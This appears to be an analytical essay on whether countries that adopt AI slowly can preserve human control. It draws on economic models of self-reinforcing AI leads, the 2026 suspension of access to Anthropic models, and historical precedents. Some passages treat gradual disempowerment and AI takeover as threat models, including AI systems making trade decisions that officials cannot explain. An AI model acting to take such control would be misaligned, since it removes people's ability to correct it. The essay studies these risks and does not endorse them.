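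Rich countries already give up a good deal of growth. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, and few of them seem to think they can keep their long holidays only if Americans get them too. But shorter hours make a country poorer by a fairly steady proportion, whereas the loss from holding back on AI could keep growing. If output fell in line with hours, it would take about eight years for a growth gap of 3.8 percentage points to reduce output as much as Germany's shorter hours do, and about eleven years for a gap of 2.6 points. Voters who accept shorter hours might not accept holding back on AI for long.

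Alliances can relieve even military pressure. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), a conference paper, found that after 1945 democracies with strong allies responded to military threats by cutting taxes in the short term and shifting public spending towards social programmes, while autocracies with strong allies raised taxes. Taxation is very different from AI, but the finding suggests that countries can respond differently to foreign threats. A small democracy might keep people in charge of its own forces if it trusted an ally to match the enemy's speed.

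The pressure to adopt AI is also weaker on institutions that face little foreign competition, such as tax offices and most schools, courts and care homes. Milner and Solstad note that firms in more competitive industries tend to adopt new technology faster. They also cite an estimate by two economists that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in how technologies spread. Professions with domestic political influence, such as judges or doctors, could therefore resist AI for a long time.

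This affects how much growth a country would lose by holding back, because most of the growth in Sytsma's model comes from laboratories and workplaces. A country could let AI agents design batteries and run warehouses while people still decided asylum claims and criminal trials. It would probably give up much less than 3.8 points of growth and would keep effective control over those decisions. But citizens whose work was no longer needed would still lose the bargaining power it gave them.

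Public services can also lose their protection from competition. As AI made other things cheaper, a court or school staffed by people would look increasingly expensive by comparison, even though a richer country could better afford it. Some public services already compete for foreign customers, such as London's commercial courts, which companies from around the world choose to settle their disputes. If another country offered a trustworthy AI ruling in two days, these companies could name its courts in their contracts instead, and English judges would face the same pressure as the insurers.

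## What countries that fall behind could lose

A country that resists this pressure and keeps people in charge of all its courts, ministries and companies would keep effective control over most of what happens inside its borders. But its citizens also care about things that other countries can affect, such as what its exports earn, whether foreign hackers can rob its banks and how many fish its boats may take from a disputed sea. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving one's goals. By that definition, a country could lose much of its control without delegating anything, because stronger countries would put more of its goals out of reach.

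Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that most of the world is at risk of falling behind. He assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American developers take most of the profits, and that power goes to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. In that case, he thinks, people in countries without a frontier developer have more to fear than Americans do, even if the AI is perfectly safe, because Americans can elect a government that taxes AI companies, shares out the money or slows AI development, while people in countries such as Italy and Kenya can't vote in American elections.

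### Disruption from abroad

AI can affect a country that does not use it. Criminals can use it to attack people anywhere. Foreign manufacturers that use it can undercut the country's exporters, and foreign AI services can undercut its accountants and translators. Leicht adds that in some fields no fixed level of AI is good enough, because the result depends on who has the better system. A bank with excellent defences in March may be vulnerable in June if attackers have a newer model by then.

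Leicht expects countries on the periphery to keep getting richer and healthier at roughly the pace people are used to, and to buy some of what the leaders invent. But they would lose leverage. Suppose a country buys a tenth of its larger neighbour's exports, so the neighbour takes it seriously when it threatens to close its market. Twenty years later, the country buys twice as much, but the neighbour exports ten times as much. The country now accounts for only a fiftieth of those exports, so the neighbour can ignore the threat, even though the country's people are much better off.

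This is relative disempowerment, except that influence passes from one country to another instead of from humans to AI. Plenty of small countries already live well with very little leverage, and some even win disputes with larger ones. In 1976 Iceland, which had no army, got Britain to accept a fishing limit of 200 nautical miles, partly by threatening to leave NATO and close an important American base. Iceland won despite its small economy because its allies needed something it had. Leicht worries that countries on the periphery would have little that the leaders needed, and would be subject to the "whims and wishes of the powerful".

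### The attraction of self-sufficiency

Leicht thinks middle powers are most likely to end up in this position by trying to avoid dependence on American AI. Suppose a government requires companies to use a domestic model that is a year behind the best foreign one. A machine-tool maker then designs its products more slowly than its foreign rivals and loses orders. The government rescues it with a tariff on imported machine tools. Carmakers now pay more for their tools, so they lose orders too and ask for their own tariff. Each measure is a reasonable response to the damage from the one before, and dropping any of them would put the protected firms out of business.

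Keeping AI out might look like a success for years. If AI causes mass layoffs and political turmoil in the United States and China, voters elsewhere will be glad their government kept it out. Leicht expects that by the time the benefits abroad become obvious, opening up again will be very painful.

Leicht's view has some historical support. Latin American governments protected their industries for decades, and the policy ended badly in many of these countries. South Korea and Taiwan protected theirs and later competed successfully in world markets, but Leicht points out that such countries were growing faster than the rest of the world while they did so. He doubts that Europe's ageing economies could do the same against rivals with better AI. China is some evidence against his view, since it shut out Google and Facebook and produced internet giants of its own. But few middle powers have a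 market as large as China's, and building frontier AI takes a great deal of computing power. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China had 15%.

Leicht's argument is about whether a country uses the best AI, which is separate from who makes its decisions. The argument gives a country little reason to automate its courts, and a government that built its own model could still let that model run everything.

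His remedy also has drawbacks. He advises middle powers to offer American companies sites, electricity and money for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. He admits that this means accepting "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and a degree of geopolitical submission. A country would give up some control now to avoid losing more later, and it would rely on the supplier to keep its side of the bargain. He also advises these countries to make it easier for workers to change jobs, as Denmark does with retraining and generous but temporary unemployment pay.

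### Access to the best models in 2026

Events in the spring and summer of 2026 gave countries reason to doubt that they could rely on a supplier. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Leicht writes that the initial list contained no foreign firms or governments.

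Anthropic then wanted to add about 70 companies. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted the company's reply: "Compute is not a constraint." On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. The European Union also gained access in June, after weeks of talks. The first users therefore had a head start of about two months.

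The most drastic restriction came ten days later, on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm, covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

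A European Commission spokesman said the order underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

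The June order is weaker evidence for Leicht's argument than the events of April and May. Americans lost the models too, so no American company gained a head start, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But the order shows how quickly a supplier can cut off a foreign customer. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and a ministry abroad that moved its work to the model on Thursday would have had to move it back on Friday night.

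How much a shorter delay matters depends on how fast the world is changing. If a follower stays two months behind the leader and both economies grow by 3% a year, the leader is about 0.5% richer. If both double in size every year, the leader is 12% richer. Leicht worries that the effects of a permanent two-month delay could compound, but the percentage gap widens only if growth speeds up, the delay lengthens, or the leader uses its two months to take something that followers cannot get later, such as a patent or a rival's secrets.

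Leicht expects the delay to lengthen because computing is getting too expensive for companies close behind the leaders, and Chinese developers seem to be giving up publishing models that anyone can download. In June 2026 he estimated the delay for downloadable models at about four months. These models matter for control because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy that a country runs on its own computers.

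### How a lead could grow by itself

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether, if growth speeds up, the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone or breaking any international rules.

Economies have recently grown at a fairly steady percentage each year. If two countries both grow by 2% a year and one starts out twice as large, it stays twice as large. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. (He notes that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.) He illustrates it with this formula:

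Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the initial size of the economy, and t is the time that has passed. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its current size, so larger economies grow faster. With k = 0.01 and time in years, an economy of size 2 starts out growing by 2% a year and an economy of size 1 by 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
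|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 48 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 |

For the first 20 years, hardly anyone would notice the gap widening. By year 48, the larger economy is growing 50% a year, and the smaller country's share of their combined output has fallen from a third to less than 4%, even though its economy has nearly doubled. The formula makes the larger economy infinite at year 50, so growth would have to slow at some unknown point before then.

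The formula assumes that countries don't trade. Davidson points out that when countries trade extensively, their combined size matters, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If the United States has size 1 and everyone else trades as a bloc of size 3, then with the same k, the bloc would be 21 times as large after 30 years. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might exceed half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

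Davidson also considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. For example, the United States would have to work out for itself how to make the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on. He imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two-thirds. If the United States had more than half of world output before, it would still have more than half afterwards, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. A government might accept that loss, or threaten to end trade to get better terms. This is the least convincing of his replies, because American output fell by less than a third in the Great Depression and voters still punished the governing party severely.

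### Copying and catch-up growth

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. A leader has to invent new technology, while everyone else can buy, imitate or steal it. This is why Japan and later China could grow much faster than the United States for decades, which economists call catch-up growth.

Countries have tried to prevent copying before, with little success. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America with the designs memorized and soon helped build a successful mill in Rhode Island. By the end of the 1870s, the American economy was larger than Britain's.

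AI could be just as hard to keep secret. In Davidson's view, OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Customers can also train another model on the answers of one they have paid to use, or take apart a robot they have bought. American companies would compete to sell AI to foreigners, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in their existing factories. Those robots, and the next generation that they built, would be in Germany.

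To prevent this, a government would have to block a huge number of profitable sales, which would make its own people poorer. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run the economy, or the United States and its allies could jointly try to outgrow authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with export controls on AI chips. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying.

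Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owned yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country had 90% of the world economy when it became possible to collect the rest of the Sun's energy, and took 90% of it, other countries could copy all its technology and still not catch up. Davidson leaves open whether they would let this happen.

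Copying may also help middle powers much more than poor countries. A design costs almost nothing to copy, but a factory full of robots is expensive, and Davidson's example works because Germany already has the factories. South Korea began its rise by exporting clothes, plywood and wigs, which it could make cheaply because wages were low. If robots made these things even more cheaply, other poor countries would have trouble starting the same way. Faster growth would also widen the gap created by a given delay. If two countries follow the same path ten years apart, the leader is 22% richer when growth is 2% a year, but more than five times as rich when growth is 18%.

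### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Whether copying can keep up with a lead that feeds on itself is also the main question for Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. That is RAND's term for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until rivals can no longer catch up. Davidson's formula depends on how large each economy is. Sytsma instead models the gaps between a leader and a follower:

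- the technology gap, or how much better the leader's AI is
- the deployment gap, or how much more the leader uses AI in its economy
- the hardware gap, or how many more chips, data centres and power stations the leader has to run it

Some runs of the model add a gap in other capital, such as ordinary buildings and machines. Together, these gaps determine how much richer the leader is.

When there is enough hardware and the initial head start has faded, two equations describe what happens each year:

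change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap

If λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies the leader. β measures how much wider use improves a country's AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in that AI increase its use. But the lead reinforces itself if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂.

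In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. The product of β and ρ (0.81) is far larger than the product of the λs (0.04), so the gaps grow even though the follower is good at copying. If both gaps start at 1 (they are logarithms, so this means a lead of about 2.7 to 1), the technology gap at first widens by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year. In another example, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. With the same starting gaps, the technology gap at first shrinks by 0.2 a year, and the two countries end up roughly equal.

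A shortage of hardware slows the leading country, but it can also protect its lead. A richer country can afford more data centres, which let it use AI more widely, learn more from that use and become richer still, while the follower faces the same shortage with less money. The lead can also grow more directly, if AI becomes so good at AI research that a technology gap widens on its own. In the model, this means that λ₁ is positive.

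Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months. In about 21% of the runs, the gaps tended to close. In about 51%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining 28%, the lead reinforced itself but grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. A longer initial advantage made the 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

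The 51% figure depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so it is not an estimate of how likely such a gap is. AI sped up its own improvement in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. This happens when λ₁ is positive, and Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which made it positive in roughly five runs out of eight. Nearly four in five of those runs reached a 100-fold gap. Only about one in eighteen of the others did, almost always because the leader spent its extra income on hardware. The same model therefore implies that extreme dominance is unlikely if AI does not speed up its own progress in a way rivals cannot copy.

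The model also assumes that AI can do everything people do, though Sytsma shows that a lead could still reinforce itself without that assumption. The model leaves out trade in goods and services, which could let the follower benefit from the leader's inventions. It measures income, so it cannot show whether a much richer country would coerce others.

### Acting before the gap widens

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under a policy he calls "full-stack denial", the follower and its partners restrict the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows both its research and its use of AI. Under "ecosystem containment", they use technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table covers runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap.

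| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided when AI speeds up its own progress | 100-fold gap avoided when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Starting denial earlier helps most when AI speeds up its own progress. Strong denial then prevents the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of cases if it begins while the gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that a follower's timing may matter more than its force, and warns that waiting for clear proof could mean waiting too long. His results support this less well when AI does not speed up its own progress, though there were only about 80 such runs. In those runs, strong denial works nearly as well if it starts somewhat later, and its strength makes a great difference.

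These results are of little practical use to most countries, because withholding supplies from the leader only works if the leader depends on them. The Netherlands might be able to do this with its chipmaking machines, but Portugal could not do much on its own.

### Who would hold the control

Sytsma's model assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want and stay under human oversight. Someone in the leading country therefore keeps the control that follower countries lose, but the model does not specify who.

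The events of June 2026 suggest that the government would have the final say, at least in the United States. Anthropic disagreed with the government's order and called it a misunderstanding, but complied the same day. Segal writes that there is little question that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies.

But companies could have a great deal of power over foreign countries. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space. A company in a tax dispute with a weaker state, for instance, could threaten to cut off the state's access to its models. American companies also have much more money for AI than their government does. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the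 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks the United States has not settled whether its companies or its government should govern AI, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories and machines than everyone else combined. It would also have to keep its own government from stepping in. If it acquired $1 trillion worth of factories and machines and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected such equipment to take about a year to double, but he later decided it was more plausible.

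If Sytsma's assumption fails, AI systems themselves could hold the control. Suppose the leading country has handed its trade policy to AI and reached a stage like the fifth in the tax office example. A minister from a country where people still make every decision calls to complain about a new tariff on steel. The official who answers can legally change the tariff but cannot explain why the AI chose it or predict what would happen without it. Gradual disempowerment would then have affected people in a country that never delegated anything. Those people could not correct it, because the officials, voters and courts that might have done so are all in the leading country.

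It could be hard to tell these cases apart from the outside. In Davidson's German factory, the owners have formal control, but American AI designs the robots and tells the workers how to build them. If the company that runs the AI raises its price, or its government orders it to stop serving foreigners, the owners will learn that the company or its government can halt production. They may never find out whether people at the company decided what the robots should be able to do or left that to the AI.

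## The argument that slower countries keep a way back open

Countries that adopt AI slowly may lose income and influence, but they may also keep skills and institutions that faster countries give up. Kulveit and colleagues describe the disempowerment they fear as "global and permanent". If even one society could still run itself and help others recover, the loss would be neither global nor permanent.

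Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume a "relatively uniform technological rollout". He expects the rollout to vary because institutions differ. The United States mostly relies on companies to manage risks voluntarily. The European Union has a long history of regulating markets and protecting workers, which he thinks could help it absorb job losses without serious unrest. China's Communist Party has enough power over the economy to slow or redirect the use of AI, and enough over the media to influence public opinion of it.

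This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss differences between countries, but they expect competition to hurt the countries that hold back. The differences Jedlička describes are also mostly in law and policy, and strict laws have not stopped Europeans from using AI. In China, the Communist Party's power might preserve control only for a few leaders.

Early choices can nevertheless last. Jedlička gives the example of railway track width, which Britain settled by law in 1846 and which is very expensive to change once a country has built its network. But such differences can also disappear. American railways used more than twenty widths before the Civil War and later adopted a single standard, because trains that could cross the whole country were worth the cost of moving the rails.

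A calculation with invented numbers shows why differences between countries matter. Suppose five societies each have a 60% chance of losing control for good. If they all follow the same path, there is a 60% chance that all five lose it. If their paths are independent, that chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But there is then a 99% chance that at least one loses control, so the others have to be able to survive its failure.

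### People who can still do the work

When the tax office in the earlier example reached its fifth stage, nobody in the country could run it without AI. A neighbour that still used human assessors could lend it 200 of them. If each trained ten people a year, the office would be back to its original 5,000 assessors in two and a half years. Full recovery might take a decade, but most of that time would be spent on other work, such as simplifying a tax code that only the AI could apply.

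For this to work, the neighbour must have kept people in the same kind of job, have enough of them to spare and be willing to send them. Those people must also have relevant experience. An assessor who has only handled small family firms on paper would not be much help with a multinational whose accounts change every second.

Slow adoption might not preserve these skills by itself. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies stop investing in a skill when they expect AI to replace it. A student in the slower country who reads that AI assesses taxes abroad may decide to study something else. The country could then run short of tax assessors before it had automated anything, and the shortage would be a reason to automate.

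A government can prevent this by paying people to learn skills that seem obsolete. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed years later, in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. A skill that has disappeared from one institution is much easier to restore if another still has teachers.

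### Learning from failures abroad

Slower countries can also watch what happens to faster ones. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence that it was safe. By the time West Germany withdrew the drug in 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, but very few of them were American.

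Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar case for AI. He expects damaging accidents to become normal as organisations add AI agents to systems that are already complicated. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee and there is little time to correct errors. Jackson also cites a survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

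Jackson argues that, in the long run, a country's gain from AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopted AI later but managed it better could therefore overtake an early adopter. Suppose AI is worth $10 billion a year to each of two countries. The early adopter loses $4 billion a year to accidents. The other country starts three years later but has learned enough to lose only $1 billion a year. Nine years after the early adopter started, both have gained $54 billion, and from then on the late adopter is ahead.

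This argument works best for failures that are quick and obvious, but passive loss of control may look like success for a long time. Jedlička notes that some dangers become clear only after societies come to depend on a technology, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change. By the time most governments took global warming seriously, nearly every country had built its economy on coal, oil and gas.

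A slower country can therefore learn from a faster one's failure only if it lags by more time than the failure takes to become clear. Suppose the fast country's tax office reaches the fifth stage in 2035, and the harm becomes clear in 2045. A country four years behind, roughly the Global South's lag behind the North in chatbot use, reaches the same stage in 2039 and has made the same mistake before the harm is clear. A country fifteen years behind would not reach that stage until 2050, so it still has five years to change its plans.

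Governments could find out sooner by testing whether their agencies can still work without AI. They would also have to publish the results, and a government that had just spent billions on automation might not want its neighbours to see them.

### Other values and institutions

A society that has lost control to AI may need to see that another way of living is possible. Most East Germans could watch West German television and see how people lived there, which made it hard for their government to convince them that nothing better was available. Similarly, if one country still had human judges who could explain their rulings, people elsewhere could point to it when officials claimed that only AI could run a modern court.

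*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies ideas from American federalism to AI, argues that a system with many centres of authority is more resilient. If one centre fails, others can take over some of its work. Different societies can also try different ways of dividing power between people, governments, companies and AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that very harmful cultures have usually disappeared because the communities that held them failed in competition with others. If every country had the same AI-made culture, no healthier community would exist to compete with it. But competition protects people only if it favours societies that serve them, and it might stop doing so once AI did most of the work and the fighting.

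The argument also requires countries to remain different in practice, and imported AI could make them more alike. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. They warn that a failure in one of these services could affect many companies at once. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes countries outside the West having to adopt systems designed for other societies and trained largely on Western data.

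A country could import AI without deciding to delegate anything to it. Its judges might still write every ruling but use foreign software to find the relevant cases. Its newspapers might still employ human editors, but readers would find the articles through an AI assistant that summarised them. An update to either product could change what people in that country knew about their own laws and politics. If a hundred countries used the same products, the same update could affect all of them, so they would not be independent experiments.

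*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and DeepSeek users in China, suggests that people who strongly support their country's institutions may find it hard to trust a foreign model, however capable it is. The study warns that AI use could split into separate national systems, which might lead people in different countries to believe different things. But the same split would also make it harder for one faulty system to affect everyone.

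However, a domestic model does not necessarily keep people in control. Jedlička notes that developers' early choices about training data and rules can persist in later models, and that some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Such a model would help preserve the government's values, which its citizens may not share. A country could also hand its courts to a domestic model as completely as to a foreign one.

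### Supplies that faster countries need

Some countries make things that the leading AI developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories need. In principle, these countries could refuse to supply a leader that was losing control of its AI, or demand safeguards in return for their products.

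This would slow the growth of AI more than it would limit existing AI. If ASML stopped delivering machines and spare parts, chip production would suffer, but data centres could keep running their current chips for years. The threat would therefore be most useful before the leader had built enough computing power to run most of its economy.

To use this kind of leverage, a country must control something essential, be free to withhold it and be able to withstand the consequences. The Netherlands does not fully meet these conditions. ASML's machines contain American technology, which has helped the US government persuade the Dutch to keep the most advanced ones out of China. The Dutch would find it much harder to keep them out of the United States.

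The countries with this leverage are also not necessarily slow to adopt AI. South Korea makes much of the memory in AI chips, and a larger share of people use AI there and in the Netherlands than in the United States. Japan comes closer to being both a slow adopter and an essential supplier, but its software developers appear to be adopting AI quickly.

A supplier country can also lose its leverage by using it. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and South Korea responded by finding other suppliers and supporting its own producers. In his Forethought essay, Davidson considers it especially plausible that a leading country would gradually stop relying on its suppliers. Its economy would keep growing while it learned to make what it used to import, and the suppliers might never have an obvious moment to act.

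Davidson describes one reason for suppliers to keep their leverage. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the world economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Likewise, a country that helps the United States outgrow its rivals could be left behind next. Davidson doubts this fear would stop anyone, because the members of a bloc might share an ideology or find ways to make binding promises.

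### Countries that held back before

History offers several tests of whether a country can refuse a technology and survive.

| What the country limited | How long the limit lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: the use of guns against people | About 1638 to the 1840s and 1850s | Disorder at home, then foreign warships |
| Japan: contact with the West | 1630s to 1853 | American warships |
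| China: Western trade, which it confined to one port | 1757 to 1842 | Defeat by Britain |
| Austria: nuclear power | Since 1978 | Still in force |
| European Union: approval of new genetically modified crops | 1998 to 2004 | New labelling rules, adopted during a trade dispute |

Japan's return to the sword, the best-known example of a country giving up a technology, is partly a myth. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued in a popular 1979 book that Japan gave up guns for more than two centuries. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject this story. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745, a group of mountain villages had 436 guns for 955 households.

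Japan limited the use of guns against people. Villagers used guns to hunt and to protect their crops, but they needed permission to have one, and one village took a man's gun away because it considered him selfish. When villagers rose up against their lord, they fired guns as signals but rarely at anyone, and lords rarely fired on them. Enomoto describes this as a kind of social contract, backed by severe punishments for private violence.

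This version is more encouraging than Perrin's for people who want to limit AI. It suggests that a society can use a technology every day for two centuries and still keep it out of certain decisions. But Japan had almost no foreign enemies then, so its gunmakers had little reason to improve their weapons. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since the 1640s but kept using older matchlocks, and no foreign power took advantage of this until the nineteenth century.

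*Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) compares how Japan and China responded when the Western powers arrived. While the outside threat was weak, Japan's rulers had kept foreigners out fairly easily. In 1853 an American naval squadron sailed into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government gave in, and Western powers soon took away its right to set tariffs. In 1868 a group of regional lords overthrew the government.

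Japan did learn from another country's failure. After hearing of China's defeat by Britain, the shogun's government withdrew its order to drive foreign ships away by force. The government that later took over from the shogun went much further. Within a few years it replaced the regional domains with a central state and introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a new land tax. It put down revolts by peasants and samurai, and in 1895 Japan defeated China in a war.

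China attempted more limited reforms. From 1861 it built arsenals, shipyards and factories but left most of its institutions unchanged. Its first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was torn down in 1877 amid local unrest. The dynasty announced broad reforms only after 1900 and collapsed in 1912.

Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to size. A small or medium-sized state gains a lot from pooling its resources under one government when powerful enemies threaten it. A very large state with enemies on several sides finds it harder to reform and to coordinate its defence from one centre. The weakest states may not survive, and Korea and Vietnam both lost their independence. The theory fits these cases well, but the researchers developed it to explain them, and there are few others to test it on.

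Japan's success is a less reassuring precedent for AI than it looks. Japan kept its independence by adopting the technology and much of the social order of the countries that threatened it. A country that responded to AI-run armies and companies by handing its own army and companies to AI might also stay independent, but its people could lose the control they had tried to protect by adopting AI slowly. If Koyama and colleagues are right, middle powers could be among the quickest to do this once they felt threatened.

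A late adopter might also find it harder to catch up than Japan did. Sytsma notes that with cheaper, more efficient models, a country can have AI nearly as good as the leaders' but still have fewer data centres and fewer companies that know how to use AI.

The more recent cases are more hopeful. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected the opening of a nuclear power station that the country had already built. Austria has never opened one, but it is still rich, and neighbouring countries have not used their reactors to threaten it. It has plenty of hydropower, so it gave up relatively little. It also imports electricity from countries that use nuclear power.

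Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops had similar limits. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's halt in approving the crops, and won in 2006. By then the EU had started approving them again, but since 2015 it has let its members ban their cultivation, and more than half have done so. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya a year for animal feed. European consumers therefore depend on crops that European farmers can refuse to grow, much as a country could refuse to automate its ministries while its companies relied on foreign AI.

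The pressure from AI would resemble the pressure on Austria if AI did little more than make countries somewhat richer, and the pressure on nineteenth-century Japan if it gave some countries much stronger armies. The Pentagon's plans for AI suggest that governments expect at least some military advantage, so older cases like Japan's are probably the better guide to defence. Newer cases like Austria's may be a better guide to schools, courts and tax offices.

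### Living on other people's tolerance

A society can preserve its way of life without controlling its own future. The Amish, who number about 400,000 and live mostly in the United States, decide as communities which technologies to accept. Many still farm with horses, so they have kept skills that most Americans have lost. But they could not defend themselves against the American government. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after eighth grade, but the Amish had no power to force that decision.

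Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, the Amish control many things, including how they work and what they own, but not whether they can continue living this way. A country that adopts AI slowly could end up in the same position.

Small countries have often been able to appeal to foreign voters, courts and allies when a larger country threatened them. AI could weaken these protections when a refuge is most valuable, after the leading countries have failed, because the people who had been willing to leave the refuge alone might no longer hold power. If Americans lost control of their government, for example, the Amish could no longer rely on its judges, and a small country could no longer rely on American voters to object to an invasion.

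### How fast the leaders could grow

Slower countries would need to stay independent until the leaders' mistakes became clear. If that took 15 years, their independence would depend heavily on how much faster the leaders grew. The average growth gap in Sytsma's study of AI agents is 3.8 percentage points. If slower countries grew by 2% a year, that gap would make a leader about 1.7 times as rich relative to them as it was at the start. Many countries already live safely beside neighbours at least 1.7 times as rich. With a gap of 26 points, as in his more extreme simulations, the leader's relative income would rise about thirtyfold. The leader could then buy or replace almost anything that slower countries had to offer.

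Modest economic growth in the faster countries would not be enough to keep the slower ones safe if it came with a large military lead. In 1839 China's economy was much bigger than Britain's, but Britain had better ships and guns. Slower countries would need weapons or allies that could still deter an attack. Nuclear weapons might let a few of them hold out against a much richer country, unless AI made it possible to disable those weapons.

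Failures in the leading countries would also have to stay mostly within their borders. Jackson warns that AI accidents could spread through supply chains, infrastructure and information systems, so a country might suffer from a failure in technology it had chosen not to use. Slow adoption would do little to stop an AI takeover. Even against passive loss of control, it helps only if some countries stay far enough behind to see the danger but strong enough to act on what they learn.

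## Whether countries could agree to keep humans in charge

A slow adopter would be safer if the leading countries also kept people in charge of their armies and economies. Governments could try to arrange this by treaty. If each country delegates decisions to AI mainly because its rivals do, they could all stop together and none would fall behind.

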